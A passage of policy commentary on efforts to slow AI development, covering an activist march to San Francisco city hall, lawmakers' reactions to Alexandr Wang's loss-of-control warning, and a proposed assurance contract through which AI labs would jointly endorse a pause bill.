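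Stop the AI Race has made the same shift. After asking lab chiefs for promises in March and July, its supporters marched to San Francisco's city hall in September to ask the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce pacing within the city. Mediafax's *„Extincția este pe masă* reports that dozens of people took part. In *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, Trazzi explained that Amodei and Altman had called for government intervention and Washington had not answered. Even a willing mayor could have done little about models that labs train in data centres elsewhere.

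One argument for public statements is that they help make a law possible. Legislators need to believe that the danger is real and that colleagues and voters would back them. Alaga and Schuett expected each publicised pause to make stricter rules more acceptable, though they warned against overstating the effect.

In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned publicly that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by asking how many more AI engineers and scientists would have to issue warnings before Congress regulated the industry. Senator Bernie Sanders renewed his call for action, but he already had a bill for a pause. Wang's warning gave supporters of regulation another argument, but there is no sign yet that it changed a vote.

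The labs could do more by using an assurance contract to support a law. Each could agree to endorse the same bill if the other three did too. The bill's text would define what they were endorsing, and everyone could see whether each lab had endorsed it. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1961, American courts have generally allowed competitors to lobby together, even for laws that restrict competition. A lab could still work against the bill in private, and the bill would not bind labs in China. Trump, who rejected new guardrails in September, would have to sign it unless two thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto.
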